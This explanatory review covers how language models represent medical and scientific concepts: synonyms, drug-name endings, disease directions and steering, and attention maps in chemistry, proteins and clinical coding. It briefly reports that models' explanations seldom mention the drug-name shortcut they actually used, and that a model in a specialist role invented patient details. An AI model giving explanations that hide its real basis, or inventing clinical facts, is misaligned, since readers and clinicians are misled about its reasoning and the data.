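One medical condition can have dozens of names, much as aspirin has both a name and a SMILES string. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a database from the US National Library of Medicine, groups names that mean the same thing under one concept. It combines 190 vocabularies, including SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records. A recent release contains 3.49 million concepts and 17.39 million names, according to *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026). "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same concept, so a model that has learned the concept should represent them similarly.

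### Medical words in pieces

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually break rare words into pieces. *MedEIR* (2025) gives examples of a general-purpose tokenizer splitting "ibuprofen" into "ib", "up", "ro" and "fen", and "amoxicillin" into "am", "ox", "ici" and "llin". No single piece identifies either drug, so the model has to combine the pieces before it can represent the drug.

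*Specialised or Generic?* (2025) found that a general tokenizer averaged 2.7 tokens per word on radiology text, while a tokenizer built for that text kept whole every word that occurred at least three times. Models without pre-training did better with the specialised tokenizer. After pre-training, models using general tokenizers sometimes performed almost as well, perhaps because they had learned which pieces belong together. Some developers avoid splitting medical words by adding them to the vocabulary, as in *Baichuan-M1* (2025).

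Splitting may be more harmful in languages other than English. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) reports that tokenizers break Arabic medical text into smaller pieces than English text, and suggests this is one reason models lose more accuracy in Arabic as tasks get harder. On general text, *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models usually do better when every word in the input is a single token, but tokenizers mostly split rare words, which would be harder for models anyway.

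### Different names for the same thing

To test whether a language model has learned that two names mean the same thing, one could run synonyms from UMLS or SNOMED CT through the model and compare its vectors at each layer. Most of the available evidence instead comes from embedding models, which are usually smaller and turn a whole phrase into one vector.

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared three models. Two general models gave "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" cosine similarities of 0.59 and 0.64, and a medical model gave 0.88. For "liver metastases" and "metastatic lesion in liver", the general models gave 0.86 and 0.88, and the medical model gave 0.79. The general models seem to rely more on shared words. According to the study, "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" can also have very similar embeddings.

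Training a model on biomedical text does not always prevent it from confusing medical concepts. In *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*, BioBERT, a version of BERT trained this way, placed "absent ankle jerks" slightly closer to "absent knee jerk reflex" than to its synonym "absent ankle reflexes".

Two vectors can also be close because the concepts are clinically related. *Semantic Analysis of SNOMED CT Concept Co-occurrences in Clinical Documentation using MIMIC-IV* (2025) studied hospital notes and found many similar pairs that matched known links between diagnoses, procedures and body functions, including links missing from SNOMED CT's hierarchy. Closeness is useful for finding related conditions but not for deciding whether two diagnoses are the same. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) compares diagnoses in UMLS first and uses an embedding model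 only when that fails, because the model places some different but related diseases very close together.

UMLS is not a perfect standard for such tests either, because software has to match each phrase to a concept and can choose the wrong one. Zeng and colleagues checked the matches that two common programs made for 40 answer options from medical exam questions. Only 47% of one program's matches and 36% of the other's were correct. A large automatic test of synonyms would therefore partly measure matching errors.

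The abbreviation "LVEF" can mean the same heart measurement as "ejection fraction", while "PE" can mean pulmonary embolism, pulmonary edema or physical examination, as *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) points out. A transformer starts with the same embeddings for "PE" in every note and has to use the surrounding words to work out which meaning applies. Comparing isolated phrases cannot show how well it does this.

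The evidence on how models represent brand and generic drug names comes from their outputs. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found that models' scores on medical exam questions fell by 1–10% when brand names were swapped for generic ones or the reverse (*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, 2024). The models may represent the two names for a drug differently, but they may also have memorised the original questions and done worse because the wording changed.

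Models connect the antidepressant sertraline with its brand name, Zoloft, to some extent. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that the brand name appeared in 16.5% of responses recommending the drug when the user was a clinician and 35.3% when the user was a patient. The models can therefore vary the name to suit the reader, but this does not establish that both names lead to similar vectors.

### Medical terms inside Llama

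In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) used UMLS definitions to study how a generative model processes medical terms. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text. In one task, the models read a sentence from a health record and chose the right definition of a term from five options. In the other, they decided whether a word was medical jargon in its context, as "tears" is when it refers to torn muscle.

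The general model chose the right definition 76.1% of the time and the medical model, UltraMedical, 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The general model was clearly better at recognising jargon, scoring 58.8% against 53.1%. UltraMedical tended to call ordinary words jargon, which accounted for 367 of the 368 words that it alone got wrong.

Keng and Sun then scored each attention head and feed-forward layer by how often its direct contribution to the logits favoured the right answer. On the definitions task, the same four components ranked highest in both models, and the full rankings were similar. Medical training seems to have changed how strongly the model relied on certain components more than it changed where the model processed the terms.

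Most of the high-scoring components were in layers 17 to 31. Early layers may still be important, because the method measures only what a component adds directly to the answer. A head in layer 3 that joined the pieces of "hydromyelia" could be essential and still score close to zero.

### What a drug's ending tells a model

Many drug names have an ending that marks their class, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics. A model can use this ending to classify a drug it has no other information about. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and found that models often treated them as real members of the class their ending suggested.

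To find out how much models rely on endings for real drugs, they replaced the stem, the ending or both with invented syllables. Suppose that a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.9 for "ampicillin", 0.7 with only the real ending, 0.2 with only the real stem, and 0.1 when both are invented. The affix score is the share of the total effect that the ending produces alone:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ending}} - p_{\text{neither}}}{p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{neither}}} = \frac{0.7 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.75$$

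The stem's score is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.125. The remaining 0.125 appears only when the stem and ending occur together, which suggests that the model recognises this particular drug. Mo and colleagues averaged these scores over ten sets of invented syllables for each of 653 drugs, then classified each drug by its highest score. The table gives the number of drugs in each category for two models with seven billion parameters. The models either chose a definition or answered whether the drug treats a given condition.

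| Main source of the signal | Olmo 3, definition | Olmo 3, treatment | Qwen 2.5, definition | Qwen 2.5, treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole name | 115 | 172 | 157 | 187 |
| Ending | 120 | 80 | 206 | 110 |
| Stem | 11 | 34 | 9 | 60 |
| Mixed | 23 | 33 | 31 | 38 |
| No reliable signal | 384 | 334 | 250 | 258 |

*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a summary by Olmo's developer, Ai2, describes the last category as drugs that the model shows no real sign of knowing. This description is fair for the definition task, where Olmo favoured the right one of four options for only 24% of these drugs. It's less certain for the treatment task, which measures how readily the model answers yes. A model that answers yes to every name also produces no signal, even if it has learned the real drugs well. Meditron, a medical version of Qwen 2.5, had no reliable signal for 474 drugs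 in this task, but it also treated most invented names as real.

Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find where a drug name's ending has its effect. They took activations from a name with a real ending and inserted them while the model processed a wholly invented name. This made the correct definition more probable, mainly when they patched the last token of the drug's name in roughly layers 2 to 10, or the last token of the prompt in later layers. The model seems to add the drug's class to the vector at the name and then carry it to the position where it answers. A name's affix score was not significantly related to how the tokenizer split the name.

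For drugs that the model recognized mainly by the endings of their names, patching from the real name had little more effect than patching from an invented name with the same ending. The model represented the drug's class but apparently little about the individual drug. This can cause errors when drugs with the same ending work differently. Olmo, for example, attributed the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant, to antazoline, an antihistamine.

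The models' explanations rarely mentioned the shortcut. In a sample of 70 drugs whose signal came mainly from the end of the name, Olmo chose the right definition 56 times, but only three of those 56 explanations mentioned the ending.

### A map of medical knowledge

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, looked for the layers that process different kinds of medical knowledge. They studied Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, its medical version MedGemma, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, using four methods:

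- UMAP, a method for projecting long vectors into fewer dimensions, to see whether related prompts form groups.
- Weight saliency, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly each layer's weights affect an answer.
- Lesioning, which skips one layer at a time while another language model rates the damage to the response.
- Activation patching, applied to one layer at a time.

They combined the results into a map for each model. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, numbered from 0.

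| Knowledge | Layers in Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Drug doses | 0–40, with inconclusive results |

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that Llama stores most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. In Qwen and GPT-OSS, most of the analyses pointed to the second half, so the result does not generalise across models.

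The map is also less precise than it looks, because the methods tested different knowledge. For age, the UMAP analysis used sentences such as "He is 20 years old", while the saliency analysis used a prompt about when someone legally becomes an adult. The lesioning prompt was about how long people live, and the patching prompts were about likely diagnoses for a patient aged 75 and one aged 5. If all four methods point to the same layers, those layers might matter for age in general, or for any short question. A control with non-medical prompts would help separate these possibilities.

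For UMAP, the map marks the layers where grouping increases fastest, not where it is strongest. For example, it places Llama's representations of drugs in layers 15 to 45, but they group most clearly by medical specialty in layer 78.

### Drugs by specialty, and the break at 18

To measure how well drugs form groups, Marinescu and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each drug, let $a$ be its average distance to others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

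$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If a heart drug's average distance is 4 to other heart drugs and 5 to the nearest other group, its score is 0.2. A score of 1 means the groups are perfectly separate, and a negative score means the drug is closer to another group than to its own.

At its best layer, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.19 when the researchers grouped drugs by medical specialty and 0.07 when they grouped them by mechanism of action. Both scores are low, and their margins of error overlap. But ten of the eleven models they tested, including six further medical models, scored higher for specialty, and the other, GPT-OSS, scored the same for both. Many of the medical models derive from Llama, so their results are not fully independent evidence.

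One plausible explanation is that medical texts often discuss drugs given to the same patients together, even when the drugs work differently. The prompts may also have encouraged this grouping, since each was a sentence such as "A patient takes Atorvastatin", which doesn't mention how the drug works.

The age results come from similar sentences for every age from 1 to 100. In the UMAP plots, the ages form a line that bends and changes direction between layers. In layer 37 of Llama, the line breaks between 17 and 18 for prompts about "she", and Marinescu and colleagues found a similar break for "he" and "someone". They suggest that the model separates minors from adults and may treat them differently in other ways.

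The break between ages 17 and 18 in the UMAP plot may come from the projection rather than from the model. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 in this study, and arranges the points so that neighbours stay close together. It does not reliably preserve larger distances, so a slight gap in the model's vectors can look wide in the plot. Another reason for doubt is that age was almost perfectly linear in most of Llama's layers, with an average R² of 0.98. A better test would measure the distances between the original vectors for consecutive ages. An unusually large distance between 17 and 18 would show that the projection did not create the break.

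The same caution applies to the study's description of disease progression as circular. The researchers wrote nine sentences for each of four diseases, from good health to death, and found that some late stages were closer to good health than earlier stages. But the sentences differ in wording as well as in disease stage. "Someone is unable to walk without assistance", a late stage of Parkinson's disease, may resemble "Someone is healthy with no symptoms" partly because neither describes a specific symptom such as a tremor.

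### Directions for groups of diseases

Hospital records provide more realistic text, along with expert labels. After a patient leaves hospital, a trained coder reads the notes and assigns standard diagnosis codes, mainly for records and billing. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used these codes to look for directions that represent diseases. They sorted 8,617 discharge summaries from a US hospital database by main diagnosis into 17 broad groups, such as circulatory diseases and mental disorders. They tested five Qwen models and six Gemma models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters each.

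For each note, they averaged the residual vectors of all its tokens at a given layer and used a sparse autoencoder to turn the average into feature strengths $z$. The direction for a group $C$ is

$$v_C = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar{z}_C - \bar{z}_{\text{other}})$$

where $\bar{z}_C$ is the average for notes in the group, $\bar{z}_{\text{other}}$ is the average for all other notes, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns feature strengths back into a residual vector. Suppose that a feature for chest pain averages 3 in circulatory notes and 1 elsewhere, while a feature for hospital admission averages 2 in both. The differences are 2 and 0, so the direction contains chest pain but not admission. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the representations they find this way clinical concept centres.

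They first tested how well a single feature could identify each group on notes they had not used to choose it. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random note from the group activates the feature more than a random note from outside it, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. At the best layer, the best features averaged 0.80–0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70–0.90 in the Gemma models. A probe using the whole vector reached 0.90–0.93 in ten of the eleven models, so one feature often contained most of the information the probe could use.

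The Qwen directions also worked on patients' questions, though less well. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC fell from 0.868 on hospital notes to 0.815 on questions. In the smallest Qwen base model, it fell from 0.792 to 0.630. The directions therefore depend only partly on the style of discharge summaries, but some depend on it heavily.

### Features that need more than a diagnosis

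A feature could separate the groups by responding only to disease names. To check for this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten best features for each group and counted how many became active on other kinds of text. The table gives the range of averages for the Qwen models.

| Text | Active features out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full notes from the group | 10 |
| Name of the diagnosis alone | 2.0–2.7 |
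| Title of the group | 1.3–2.9 |
| Full notes from a neighbouring group | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sport or food | 0–0.016 |

Only two or three of the ten features respond to a label such as "acute myocardial infarction". The rest respond to something else in a patient's notes, perhaps symptoms, test results or treatment. A probe trained on disease names might miss these features. A model could also represent a patient's condition well even if its vectors for two synonyms differed.

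Length cannot fully explain why a full note activates more features than the diagnosis alone. A longer text gives each feature more chances to become active, but notes from neighbouring groups are also long, and they activate fewer features than the diagnosis does. The features could still be responding to particular words, such as "stent" or "troponin" in notes about heart attacks, without combining information from across the note. Removing those words from the notes would test this.

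The contrast is probably smaller than ten features to two or three. According to the paper, all ten are active on full notes "by construction", because the researchers chose them for their performance on such notes. But a feature that was active on every note in its group and on only 3–6% of notes from a neighbouring group would separate the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.94. Even the best single features had a lower average AUC than this when separating their group from all the others.

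### Steering towards a diagnosis

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the directions affect the models' answers. They asked each model to choose a note's group from 17 lettered options, and added the correct group's direction at the last token. They used half of the notes to choose the best layer and strength, then measured how much the probability of the correct letter changed on the other half.

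The researchers designed four controls. The first used directions built from randomly shuffled diagnosis labels, the second used the direction for a wrong group, and the third used random directions of the same length. The fourth used the unembedding vector for the correct letter, to test whether steering merely made the model more likely to write that letter. For this task, the paper reports figures only for the last two. In most of the models, random directions either had much less effect than the correct direction or did harm. The unembedding vector did not reproduce the effect, and in the Qwen model they checked, it was nearly perpendicular to the disease directions.

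| Model | Original probability | Change with steering | Advantage over random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| Gemma 3 4B, pretrained | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |

The evidence is good for the Qwen models and weaker for the Gemma models. In the pretrained Gemma 3 4B, steering with the correct direction raised the probability by less than 0.01. Its advantage over random directions looks larger because they lowered the probability by 0.035. In two other Gemma models, the correct direction did no better than a random one.

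From the seventh option onwards, the list of options also pairs disease groups with the wrong codes. For example, it gives circulatory diseases the codes for respiratory ones. This error may have lowered the models' original accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain the gains because it affects steered and unsteered answers alike. If the researchers also used these code ranges to sort the notes, several of the directions have the wrong names.

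Steering with a simpler direction, the difference between the average residual vectors, worked less well. In Qwen3 8B Base, it raised the probability by at most 0.003, compared with 0.038 for the autoencoder's direction at the same layer. Steering worked well only at some depths, although the groups were almost equally easy to read throughout the model.

In a more realistic test, the models wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 notes while the researchers steered them towards the correct group. Steering produced 1.1 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes in Qwen3 8B Base, 2.3 in Qwen3.5 9B Base and 1.2 in Gemma 3 4B, though the Gemma gain could be due to chance. Steering in random directions did not help, and steering towards wrong groups made the answers worse.

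These gains depend on knowing the correct group in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that a hospital often has this information, because it knows which department is using the model. But a patient in a heart clinic may have a lung disease, and steering towards circulatory diseases could then make the diagnosis worse.

### What clinicians preferred

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether clinicians prefer responses in which the relevant direction is more active. Qwen3.5 27B answered questions about bones, joints and muscles three times: with no assigned role, as a specialist in that field, and as a specialist in another field. For each response, the researchers measured how much more active the musculoskeletal direction was than the average of all 17 directions. They predicted that clinicians would prefer the response with the higher value.

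A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the responses without knowing which role had produced them. After the researchers excluded three cases that required looking up literature, 228 judgements on 38 cases remained, including 34 ties. The prediction matched 55.7% of the judgements that were not ties, which is compatible with chance. It matched 66% in the half with the largest differences in activity and 76% (38 of 50) in the top quarter. Both raters judged the same responses, so many of the judgements are not independent and the result is less certain than their number suggests.

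The measure may mainly detect whether a response stays on topic. The prediction worked best when one response came from the model in the wrong specialist role, which sometimes introduced irrelevant material. One such answer about back pain overemphasised cancer and blood diseases. When raters chose between a response with no role and one with the right specialist role, the prediction matched only 48% of their judgements. They more often preferred the response with no role, partly because the specialist role led the model to invent details, in one case a full set of vital signs for a patient.

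### A diagnosis the prompt does not mention

The directions in that study cover broad groups of diseases. In one example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace a single diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the symptoms that suggest it to the answer it influences. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. When asked which one other symptom the doctor should ask about, the model answers "visual disturbances".

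That question makes sense if the doctor suspects pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but neither the prompt nor the answer mentions the condition. In the attribution graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activate features for pre-eclampsia, which then activate features for its other signs, including vision problems.

The researchers tested this by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features. The model then suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. The unstated diagnosis therefore influenced the model's choice of question. This example does not show how often the model handles cases this way, and the researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

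## Do attention maps reveal the science a model has learned?

So far, the evidence about chemical and medical concepts has come mostly from probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions. Many scientific papers use the simpler method of comparing a model's attention map with something already known, such as the distances between a molecule's atoms, and treating a match as a sign that the model has learned the science. The value of a match depends on what else could have produced it and whether anyone changed the model or its input to check.

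### Distances between atoms

*Large-Scale Chemical Language Representations Capture Molecular Structure and Properties* (Ross, Belgodere and colleagues, 2021) introduced MolFormer, whose largest version was trained on SMILES strings for 1.1 billion molecules. The strings give no coordinates, so the researchers tested whether attention still reflects a molecule's three-dimensional shape. For 7,806 small molecules of known shape, they computed the cosine similarity between the averaged attention map and a table of the distances between atoms.

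The similarity was about 0.60 for atoms up to 2 ångströms apart (a carbon–carbon single bond is about 1.5 ångströms long), 0.73 for atoms 2 to 4 ångströms apart, and 0.21 for atoms further apart. Ross and colleagues conclude that MolFormer learns spatial relations between atoms.

But cosine similarity is a poor measure for this purpose, because attention weights and distances are all positive. Suppose three pairs of atoms are 2.5, 3 and 3.5 ångströms apart. A map that gives every pair the same attention contains no information about distance, yet its similarity to these distances is 0.99. Weights that rise with distance (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) score 0.97, and the same weights in reverse order still score 0.87. The published figures therefore need to be compared with a baseline, such as a uniform map or one based on how far apart two atoms are in the string.

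Other details suggest the measure reflects something besides learning. In the main model, the similarity for each range of distances changes by less than 0.01 between the first layers and the last. A version with a different attention mechanism scored almost the same, although it made much larger errors when predicting quantum-chemical properties. The paper shows attention maps that resemble the bonding patterns of two molecules, but the researchers picked molecules with high similarity scores. The comparison involved no intervention on the model, so it's weak evidence that MolFormer represents shape and no evidence that its predictions depend on these attention patterns.

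### Matching atoms before and after a reaction

The best case for attention maps in chemistry is RXNMapper, which Schwaller, Hoover and colleagues (2021) describe in *Extraction of organic chemistry grammar from unsupervised learning of chemical reactions*. It does atom-mapping, which means it identifies which atom in the starting materials became each atom in a reaction's product. Chemists need atom maps to extract general reaction rules from reaction records, and making them by hand is slow.

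The researchers trained a small transformer to fill in hidden tokens in 2.8 million reactions from patents, written as SMILES with all atom maps removed. They noticed that some attention heads connected atoms in the product to the matching atoms in the starting materials. To choose one, they tested combinations of model, layer and head on 996 reactions that a rule-based program had already mapped. The best was head 6 in layer 11, out of 96 heads in that model.

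An algorithm then turns this head's attention into a map:

1. For each pair of atoms, one from the product and one from the starting materials, add the attention in both directions. Ignore pairs of different elements.
2. Match the pair with the highest total.
3. Multiply the attention between the neighbours of these two atoms by 90, because atoms that are neighbours before a reaction usually remain neighbours.
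4. Repeat until every product atom has a match.

Suppose that a carbon in the product has an attention score of 0.3 with one starting carbon and 0.01 with another. If the algorithm has just matched the product carbon's neighbour to an atom next to the second starting carbon, it raises the 0.01 to 0.9 and chooses that carbon instead. RXNMapper's accuracy therefore depends on both the head and the algorithm. The rule about elements, however, made almost no difference, which suggests that the head already matched carbon with carbon and oxygen with oxygen.

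On 49,000 other reactions, 96.8% of the maps matched those from the rule-based program. The researchers checked the 1,551 disagreements by hand.

| Result of the check | Reactions |
|---|---|
| RXNMapper was wrong | 284 |
| The two maps were equivalent | 415 |
| RXNMapper's map was better | 436 |
| The reaction record was questionable | 369 |
| The record lacked key reagents | 47 |

Accuracy rose to 99.4% after the researchers left out questionable reactions and counted equivalent maps as correct. They checked only the reactions on which the two programs disagreed, so this figure misses any errors that both made. RXNMapper also handled some difficult reactions that rearrange the carbon skeleton, on which several commercial and open-source tools failed. Its errors include tracing an oxygen atom to the wrong starting material.

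This is strong evidence that the head's attention contains information about where atoms come from. The training was unsupervised, but finding the right head required reactions with known atom maps. The paper reports no experiment that removes the head, so it is unclear whether the model needs it to fill in hidden tokens. A chemist who only wants the atom map can use the head either way.

### Which parts of a protein touch

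A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually written as a string of letters, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch in the folded protein, forming a pair called a contact. If a mutation changes one of them, a matching change in the other often preserves the fold, so the two tend to evolve together. A model that has to fill in a hidden amino acid can therefore benefit from attending to the amino acids it touches.

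*BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) compared attention in five protein models with known contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that sit close together in the folded protein. It found a strong match in the deepest layers, although the models had been trained without spatial information. Later work used this match to predict contacts. According to Thorstenson's *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026), Bhattacharya and colleagues found that 6 of one model's 480 attention heads carried most of the information about contacts.

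Thorstenson ranked heads on just ten proteins with known structures, then averaged the attention maps of the best ten heads. For a protein with $L$ amino acids, he took the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs of amino acids at least 24 positions apart and measured the share that were real contacts. The competing method, the Categorical Jacobian, replaces each amino acid in turn with each of the 19 alternatives and records how the model's predictions change at other positions. This takes about $19L$ runs of the model, compared with one for attention.

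The main test used 29 proteins that had no close relatives in a large sequence database and whose structures appeared after the models' training data was collected. On these, the ten heads of ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters, reached a precision of 0.459. The Categorical Jacobian reached 0.369 and the best single head 0.396. Both methods had scored 30 to 36 percentage points higher on an older benchmark. Some of that difference may come from proteins the models had effectively seen in training, and some from the new proteins being harder.

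The method also failed on two models that read proteins in one direction. The best head in the larger model scored 0.193 on the older benchmark, compared with 0.678 for ESM-2. This limits what the result implies for general language models, most of which also read in one direction.

Accurate contact predictions do not show how a model makes them. Many researchers assume that protein models have learned the same statistics as Potts models, a classical method for finding positions that vary together across related proteins. *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships* (2022) reports that simple combinations of attention heads in one model, MSA Transformer, predicted contacts better than Potts models.

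Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested the assumption by swapping the letters that stand for amino acids throughout a protein family, for example writing every K as a W. The same positions still vary together after the swap. Batra and Keluskar proved that classical estimators give the same contacts as before. The table shows what share of its original top contacts each model still predicted.

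| Model | Letters swapped at random | Swaps only between similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Classical estimator | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Swaps between similar amino acids affect at most 15 of the 20 types, so part of the difference could come from changing fewer positions. To check, the researchers changed the same 76 of 104 positions in the protein cytochrome c in different ways. ESM-2 kept 70% of its contacts after swaps between similar amino acids and about 1% after random replacements. The models evidently rely on which amino acids occupy the positions, not only on how the positions vary together.

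The models may still have learned something about how amino acids evolve together. A model might have learned that a positively charged amino acid in one place tends to go with a negatively charged one in another. That is real knowledge about contacts, but it would be useless after the letters changed meaning. Batra and Keluskar reply that unfamiliar input cannot be the whole explanation, because the sequences stopped becoming less probable to ESM-2 after about six swapped letters, while its contact predictions kept getting worse. This doesn't rule out the possibility that the model's knowledge is tied to particular amino acids.

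Their main test also read contacts from the Categorical Jacobian, not from attention maps, although ESM-2's own trained contact predictor failed in the same way. The experiment changed the input, so it does not show which heads the models need.

### Which genes control others

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers for single-cell data. They represent a cell as a text whose tokens are genes, and they include information about how active each gene is. Some researchers read a large attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

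*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found that attention in Geneformer matches known biology. First-layer attention distinguished pairs of genes whose proteins interact from other pairs with an AUC of 0.64, and attention in a late layer identified known regulatory pairs with an AUC of 0.75. The paper is inconsistent about how much of the regulatory match remains after accounting for how active each gene is. About 76% of it disappeared in one analysis, but 97% remained according to the discussion section.

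He then used experiments in which biologists had suppressed one gene and recorded which others changed. If attention reveals regulation, the genes it links most strongly to the suppressed gene should change. He compared attention with ordinary correlation between the genes' activity, and with simple properties of each gene, such as its average activity and how much that activity varies between cells. These properties rank the genes the same way whichever gene the biologists suppressed. The table gives AUCs for a line of blood-cancer cells, with 280 suppressed genes, and a line of retinal cells, with more than a thousand.

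| Predictor | Blood-cancer cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variation in activity alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene properties combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to these | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In retinal cells, attention scored 0.747, clearly beating correlation, but a simple baseline did much better. The baseline is a list of genes that change in response to almost any disturbance, and adding attention to it did not improve the predictions. In a third dataset, where biologists activated genes instead of suppressing them, attention did worse than correlation, scoring 0.55 to correlation's 0.65.

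Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they identified known regulatory pairs, then removed up to 50 of the best. The AUC fell only from 0.704 to 0.701, which could be chance, while removing 20 random heads reduced it to 0.697. He concludes that the heads that appear regulatory have no causal role in predicting these effects.

That conclusion is less secure than the comparison with baselines. The starting value of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13, so the experiment seems to measure how removing heads affects that layer's attention map. If so, removing heads from later layers could not change the result, which would explain why removing all of layer 14 left the score exactly the same. It might also explain why random heads mattered more, since many of the best regulatory heads are probably in late layers, while random ones are spread throughout the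 model. A better test would measure the effect on the model's predictions for a cell with a suppressed gene.

Kendiukhov also acknowledges that he had no known causal network to confirm that his tests would detect regulation if it were there. However, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) used a different method and found similar results. It matched 29–59% of the features in Geneformer and scGPT to known biology, but its measure of how specifically they respond to perturbations was only 6.2%. Both models seem to have learned which genes are active together much better than which genes control others.

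### Heatmaps on clinical notes

Automatic systems for assigning diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes often highlight the text that supposedly led to each code. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, introduced an influential version called CAML. It is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words, followed by a separate set of attention weights for each of almost 9,000 codes:

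$$\alpha_\ell = \text{softmax}(H^\top u_\ell)$$

Here $H$ contains a vector for each position in the note, and $u_\ell$ is a learned vector for code $\ell$. The same discharge summary can therefore have one heatmap for heart failure and another for pneumonia.

A physician rated short snippets from CAML and three other methods without knowing which method had chosen them. For an aneurysm code, CAML and a logistic regression that only counts words selected the same passage, about treating a damaged artery in the liver, which the physician found informative. For a heart failure code, the physician did not find CAML's passage about heart valves informative, but rated the logistic regression's passage about "pump systolic dysfunction" highly informative. The paper concludes that attention finds meaningful explanations, but the ratings come from one person and measure only how plausible the explanations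 seem.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, ran a larger evaluation with a transformer. Six professional coders and two people without coding experience rated snippets as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. The attention snippets were better than those from simple linear models trained to imitate the transformer, but they helped only the professionals, so a person still needed expertise to judge whether a snippet supported the code. The evaluation included only codes that both systems had predicted and did not test whether the snippets had caused the predictions.

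Clinicians rated attention maps less favorably in *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, a paper on rehabilitation for rare diseases. They gave the maps moderate scores for clinical relevance and for helping them decide what to do. The maps sometimes highlighted features for no clear clinical reason.

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested faithfulness as well as plausibility, comparing CAML with LAAT, a recurrent model, and PLM-ICD, a transformer. With only the 200 tokens that received the most attention, about 11–16% of a note, PLM-ICD's precision fell by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set. Those tokens therefore contained much of the information needed to predict the codes, though it would be useful to compare these drops with those from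 keeping 200 random tokens.

Removing the highly attended tokens hurt PLM-ICD less than it hurt LAAT and, on older data, less than it hurt CAML. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD is better at using the remaining text. Discharge summaries are repetitive, so the highly attended tokens can be enough to predict a code without being necessary.

To measure plausibility, medical professionals marked the evidence for each code in 150 summaries. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for how well each method picked out the same tokens.

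| Source of the highlights | Match with the professionals |
|---|---|
| CAML attention | 3.1 |
| LAAT attention | 5.0 |
| PLM-ICD attention | 4.3 |
| Dictionary of medical terms linked to codes | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2 Flash, asked to find the evidence | 30.1 |

The attention scores are so low partly because each attention method selected 200 tokens per code, while the professionals marked only about 13 on average. Even a selection that contained every marked token would have scored only about 12%. But the text selected using attention also differs from the text the professionals marked. When the researchers selected 50 tokens in a test on common codes, the maximum score would have been roughly 40%, and PLM-ICD still scored only 9.5%.

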